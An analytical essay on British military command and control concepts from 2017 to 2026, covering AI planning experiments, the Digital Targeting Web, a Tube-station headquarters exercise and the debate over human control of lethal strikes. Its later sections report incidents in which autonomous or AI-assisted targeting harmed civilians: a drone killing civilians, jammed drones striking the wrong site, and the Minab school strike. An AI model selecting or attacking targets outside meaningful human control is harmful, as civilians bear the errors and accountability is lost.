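The Ministry kept the Cynefin framework for the diagnosis. It replaced the five NATO approaches in JCN 2/17 with six degrees of integration for work with partners. These no longer include Edge C2, and range from coexistence, in which organisations do not interact, to coalition, in which they hand some authority to a single body.

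The Ministry contrasted ADAPT with the older cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which it thought suited simple and complicated problems. ADAPT does more to prompt commanders to reconsider how they command as well as what they do. But it has no step for weighing the drawbacks of changing, although DCDC had considered this essential. It also begins with data gathering and diagnosis, even though the Ministry's advice for chaotic situations is to act first. The Ministry offered the model as a starting point that needed further work.

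### Who stays in control?

The Ministry wanted AI to improve human thinking "whilst ensuring a person maintains overall control and accountability". It thought the law was unlikely to let autonomous systems make military decisions alone, and did not want it to. It expected software to take over some command and control activities and reduce staff workload, but it dropped the idea of a headquarters where agents do most of the work.

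It also dropped DCDC's warning about span of command. The omission is serious because a person can keep overall control only if they are ready to take over when automation reaches its limits. The Ministry did not explain how much a person must understand or check to count as in control.

The Ministry's attitude to regulation became more constructive. DCDC had wanted to avoid restrictions that might not bind adversaries, but the Ministry now wanted to steer international agreements to discourage adversaries from turning readily available technology into unethical weapons.

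### What survived from 2017?

JCCN 1/25 kept the description of command and control as a dynamic, adaptive socio-technical system and added data to the list of its components. The specific proposals in JCN 2/17 were adopted less consistently.

| Proposal or tool in JCN 2/17 | Position in JCCN 1/25 |
|---|---|
| Senior champion | Absent |
| Learning and development centre | Absent, but there is a call for specialist C2 training |
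| Instrumented headquarters | Absent, but ADAPT relies on feedback |
| Linked experimentation environment | Absent |
| Headquarters Maturity Model | Absent |
| Offline modes | Kept, with regular practice in using limited data |
| Operating without assured space services | Kept, with work on ground-based communications and alternatives to satellite navigation |
| New career paths | Kept, with new options for C2 specialists |
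| Wargames in which commanders may fail | No wargames, but training in situations with no "right answer" |
| Further study of automated decision support | Developed into particular uses for AI |

Some of the 2017 note survives almost word for word in the 2025 note. Both notes warn against inward-looking behaviour that keeps feeding information to a commander, and both say that future commanders must study the new tools of their trade. The 2017 note's examples of those tools included AI and automation, while the 2025 note's example was relationships with partners, although the Ministry had just made AI a required attribute of C2.

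The four main measures may have partial equivalents elsewhere. The Integrated Warfare Centre, which issued JCCN 1/25, has a directorate whose job is to "develop and cohere" C2 along with targeting, cyber and other capabilities. The Centre also has a team that gathers and analyses lessons, and a modelling and simulation centre that supports experiments and wargames. These could do some of the work of the champion, the learning centre and the experimentation environment. But C2 is only one of the directorate's responsibilities, and the directorate builds new capabilities "within existing organisational structures", which DCDC had wanted to change.

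DCDC became Defence Futures in July 2024, and then Defence Futures and Force Design after a wider reform of the Ministry. These changes cannot have made it easier to keep a long-term C2 programme going.

### Smaller headquarters and the missing plan

In 2017 DCDC expected new technology and behaviour to make headquarters much smaller and more mobile. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence wrote in JCCN 1/25 that the trend towards larger deployed headquarters "must be reversed", which implies that it had not yet been reversed. The Ministry gave no staff numbers, and it blamed the trend on recent coalition operations, whose headquarters Britain does not design alone. Still, this is the paper's clearest admission that a problem identified in 2017 had persisted.

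The need had also become more urgent because long-range missiles, swarms of drones and cyber attacks now threatened large headquarters in fixed locations. The Ministry wanted many small elements, each with fewer functions, so that an enemy would find them harder to target and gain less from each strike.

Dispersal has difficulties too. Black and colleagues pointed out that every broadcast may reveal a headquarters, but a headquarters hidden too well to communicate is useless. They recommended different designs for different jobs. A headquarters directing artillery might accept a higher risk of detection in return for fast data and frequent movement, while a strategic one could sit out of range and take longer to make decisions. The Ministry also wanted ways of working that need little data, but these will be hard to combine with AI tools that need a lot of it.

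JCCN 1/25 promised a "concept implementation plan", which the Ministry would write after consulting people already working on C2. The Ministry does not appear to have published one by December 2026, though it may have an internal version. JCCN 1/25 also listed subjects for further research, including how to "implement substantial positive change in C2", without committing to any of them.

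## How do its expectations compare with military AI today?

AI can already generate courses of action for a commander, one of the jobs DCDC expected it to take on. In 2025 the US Air Force tested how well it does this in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had a week or two to write planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of its staff using traditional methods.

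Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that in the first experiment, staff with the software dealt with twice as many operational problems and found three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the project, said the machines' errors were comparable to human ones.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) covers the second experiment, in which planners had to work out how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, 400 times the rate. But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team, said that the AI's plans weren't necessarily all viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. A more favourable summary of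 the same experiment, the Royal Australian Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, describes the AI's recommendations as "comparably accurate".

A headquarters gets the full 400-fold gain only if nobody checks the plans. If, for example, an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. Claude thought people would have to do this checking for the foreseeable future.

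For the third experiment, six companies and one Air Force team brought tools, which American, Canadian and British operators tried. Henley (2026) reported in an official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best one's courses of action met that standard.

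That is a large difference, though it compares the best machines with typical people. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers had to add airfield closures and delays by hand. Claude's example of what the software got wrong in the previous round also involved weather. Even at 97 per cent, plans still need checking. If errors are independent, a batch of ten plans has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

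These were early tools, written in two weeks, and AI has improved a great deal since. DCDC's expectation was sound for this kind of problem. But a planner who matches bombers with tankers and escorts can work out beforehand whether the fuel will last, which makes the problem complicated rather than complex in Cynefin's terms. DCDC was mainly interested in campaigns, and the DASH experiments didn't test whether software can foresee how a rival government will respond to one.

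Britain may have eased one of the obstacles that Balis and O'Neill identified, the shortage of military training data. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that in August 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement giving Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs to train its military AI on battlefield data. This data will presumably be more useful for training software to recognise tanks from above than to infer an enemy general's intentions.

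Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual office staff to verify AI-generated information. Without central records of AI use, the Ministry will have trouble finding out how often staff fail to do this.

### Speed and the Digital Targeting Web

Speed is the stated purpose of Britain's main project for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. *The Digital Targeting Web* (2026), the Ministry's book of challenges for industry, says British forces must complete every step, from sensing a threat to assessing the result of a strike, faster than an adversary.

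The web is a group of connected digital services, not a single system. In a hypothetical example from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, a ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The network alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, which confirms the sighting. The network then matches the tank to the best weapon within reach, which could be another tank, an armed drone or artillery.

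The Army's contribution is Project Asgard, a digital system to help soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances. The Army took a prototype to Estonia in 2025 for NATO's Exercise Hedgehog and plans further upgrades beyond 2026. In *Killing By Code*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK counted 26 companies with contracts to develop software for the "Decide" part of Army targeting. Computer Weekly lists Oracle, BT and Deloitte among the suppliers.

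The government announced more than £1 billion for the web in 2025. The Ministry allocated £1.8 billion to it in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, and another £1.6 billion to Army drones and Asgard together. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives part of the breakdown up to 2029-30. About £740 million will go on connecting sensors, "deciders" and weapons, including imagery analysis and a secret cloud. A further £420 million is for the "digital backbone", the shared networks and data services the web will run on. The Ministry expects to spend at least £17 billion on the backbone and the web between 2030 and 2035.

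The government promised a minimum viable product (a basic usable version) in 2026 and the full web in 2027. The UK Commando Force tried the first version in Norway. In March 2026 Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, the director of the Integrated Warfare Centre, told Janes that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year. POST warned that delays to the backbone, which was already behind schedule, could also delay the web. The web is supposed to keep evolving rather than become a finished product, so whether the Ministry meets the 2027 date will depend partly on what counts as delivery. Parliament should get its first progress report on the whole investment plan by July 2027.

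In November 2026 RUSI judged that the web had strong foundations. The concept and the technical integration had both advanced significantly, but gaps remained in carrying out the Ministry's ambitions. RUSI's recommendations indicate where they are:

- The web's leaders need more authority and resources to bring budgets and organisations across Defence into line.
- Industry needs published standards to build to, and clearer signals about funding.
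- The organisations that design, check and run the web are short of digital skills.
- The armed forces need to test the web at realistic scale.
- The Ministry needs an explicit plan for connecting it with command and control, air and missile defence, and allied systems.

The first of these is close to what DCDC wanted in 2017, a senior owner with power over all of C2. The last suggests that targeting may be developing faster than the command system it is meant to serve. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026) also puts changes in procedure, culture and delegated authority first among its recommendations.

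DCDC expected the first adopters of AI to gain a significant advantage. Britain is not among the first to adopt it for targeting. Ukraine's digital ministry said that the country's combat network, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. Britain had not yet delivered any of its targeting web at that time.

For much of targeting, the race for speed does not conflict with DCDC's 2017 doubt about fast planning cycles. A tank moves, so a strike that arrives ten minutes sooner is more likely to hit it, and a drone can soon show the result. But the Ministry wants more from the web than this. In its book of challenges, it also asked for tools to find weak points in complex systems, and for "tailored targeting approaches" to disinformation and economic coercion. DCDC's doubt still applies to that work, because the effects may take months to appear.

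In another of the Ministry's scenarios, an enemy gathers forces near a border while British commanders coordinate NATO's response and try to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Acting quickly could do harm here, because each side may mistake the other's quick preparations for the start of an attack. POST cites the same concern from a 2025 UN report, that AI could accelerate crises and lower the threshold for conflict.

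### A headquarters in a Tube station

In May 2026 the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, a NATO headquarters that Britain leads, ran Exercise Arrcade Strike from disused platforms at Charing Cross Underground station in London. According to the UK Defence Journal's *British Army runs NATO corps HQ in London tube station*, hundreds of soldiers practised commanding about 100,000 troops in a fictional war set in 2030. Earlier exercises used sites such as RAF St Mawgan in Cornwall. The Aviationist's *Disused London Tube Platforms Double As NATO Command Centre* (2026) explains that the Underground site hid the headquarters from aircraft and that only the most devastating air attacks could reach it.

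In *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026), the Army's magazine, Soldier, predicts that command posts in the next war will be smaller and dispersed, probably underground and easy to relocate. The exercise supports the prediction about going underground, but a headquarters with several hundred soldiers in one station is not obviously small. The station itself also can't be moved, and a corps fighting in the Baltic states might not find an underground station to use.

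Part of the exercise was spread across sites. In ADS's *Roke supports British Army's ARRCADE STRIKE*, the technology supplier Roke says equipment at Larkhill, in Wiltshire, gathered data on simulated enemy movements and sent reports to London, where staff used them to choose a response. This resembles the dispersed arrangement that DCDC favoured. Roke, which has an interest in the system's success, described the work as early-stage.

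The arrangement depends heavily on its networks, as DCDC had warned. In the British Army's *Deep Underground*, the corps commander expected to receive "terabytes of data" and to rely on AI to combine and display it. A link between Wiltshire and central London is much easier to protect than one that crosses a battlefield.

The Army is moving in the direction DCDC expected, though the need to survive attack seems a stronger motive than new technology. AI may reduce the number of staff a headquarters needs, but Arrcade Strike is not evidence that it has yet.

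### Who decides to fire?

In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said that there must always be a human in the loop. But the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, by Charles Clover, also quotes him as saying that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop" when necessary, since adversaries would not care about having one. Clover reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Carns insisted that these views were consistent with government policy.

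The expectations in JCN 2/17 may well be consistent with current UK policy, because the policy is so loosely worded. In 2018 DCDC followed the paper with JCN 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*, which looked for the best mix of people and machines. In 2022 the Ministry published its policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy did not rule out AI in weapons, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Drone Wars UK called the policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness". An officer who approves every strike would clearly meet the requirement for human involvement, but arguably so would an officer who sets the area, the time limit and the type of target, and then lets the weapon search by itself.

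In 2024 the government told the United Nations that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that no state should. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The commitment therefore depends on what counts as context-appropriate. The Ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, do not settle this either, at least in the passage that POST quotes, where the Ministry expects AI to preserve Britain's military advantage "when operated alongside human decision-makers". POST summarises British policy as "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter than the Ministry's wording.

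The government began a review of the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026, saying that they must be "fit for the current era of threat". In November the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides that describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". This is hard to reconcile with the Ministry's public guidance for the Digital Targeting Web, in which it said that people need to remain in the loop and gave an example where human operators validate what the AI produces. Under "human by exception", people would presumably step in only when something prompted them to, which is the kind of supervision that worried DCDC when it warned about span of command. However, the slide's wording is not policy, and it could refer to sorting sensor data or to the decision to fire.

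The Ministry's guidance is not very clear. The Ministry asks for people "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which, read literally, leaves the decisions to the machine. This is surely a drafting error, and the Ministry meant the reverse. One of the guiding principles for the whole project is "Assume automation; prove trust".

People who want human involvement to be optional argue mainly from necessity. An enemy that does not wait for human approval can strike first, and jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming interferes. A senior British military official said in a December 2025 lecture that machines were "already hunting humans" there.

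They can also point to precedent. Carns said some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. An earlier POST briefing noted that automatic air defences, including the Phalanx guns that Britain operates, had been in use for over 20 years and can react to an incoming missile faster than a person could. *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, says it should be possible to train an AI to act ethically under the existing laws of war, though its author used to be more doubtful. The essay treats fighting at sea as an easier case than fighting in a crowded city.

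Opponents' first objection concerns responsibility. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions could put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. Experts in the same article agreed that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from these decisions. Cole and Wilkinson do not oppose military AI, but they want mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use it. They argue that without these measures, rapid investment may undermine the security it is supposed to provide.

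Recent incidents give the opponents considerable support. Cole and Wilkinson report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. In May of that year, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory among the Latvian military was that jamming confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong site by themselves. If so, jamming can cause autonomous systems to fail, even though it is also a reason to use them.

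A third case, the American strike that hit a school in Minab during the war in Iran, is awkward for both sides. An algorithm reportedly picked the target using out-of-date information, and the people overseeing it failed to notice. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites officials who told Bloomberg that some staff at the American headquarters relied too much on the AI in their targeting system, Maven. Having a human in the loop did not prevent the error, much as Balis and O'Neill had feared when they called the line between advice and automation a reassuring illusion. But this is a reason to keep human reviewers and give them time and independent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added software that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to reject a target. DCDC had expected machines to criticise plans as well as produce them,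 and checking targets seems a better use of a machine's speed than producing more of them.

DCDC's forecast that military AI would become less contentious has held only for its less dangerous uses. In the third DASH experiment, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen of the US Air Force was sceptical of the planning software at first but came to trust it after working with it, although some of its plans were only "about 80% solutions". DCDC expected familiarity to have this effect, but Nguyen was able to inspect and correct the software's output.

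Leaving decisions to kill to machines is at least as controversial as it was in 2017. Ministers and officers have become more willing to consider it for some decisions, but Russia's conduct and the war in Ukraine explain this better than everyday experience of civilian AI does. Al Carns's argument about adversaries is nearly the same as DCDC's in 2017, that Britain should avoid restrictions its enemies might not observe. Both were describing military pressure, which can change a government's policy without persuading anyone that the objections were wrong.
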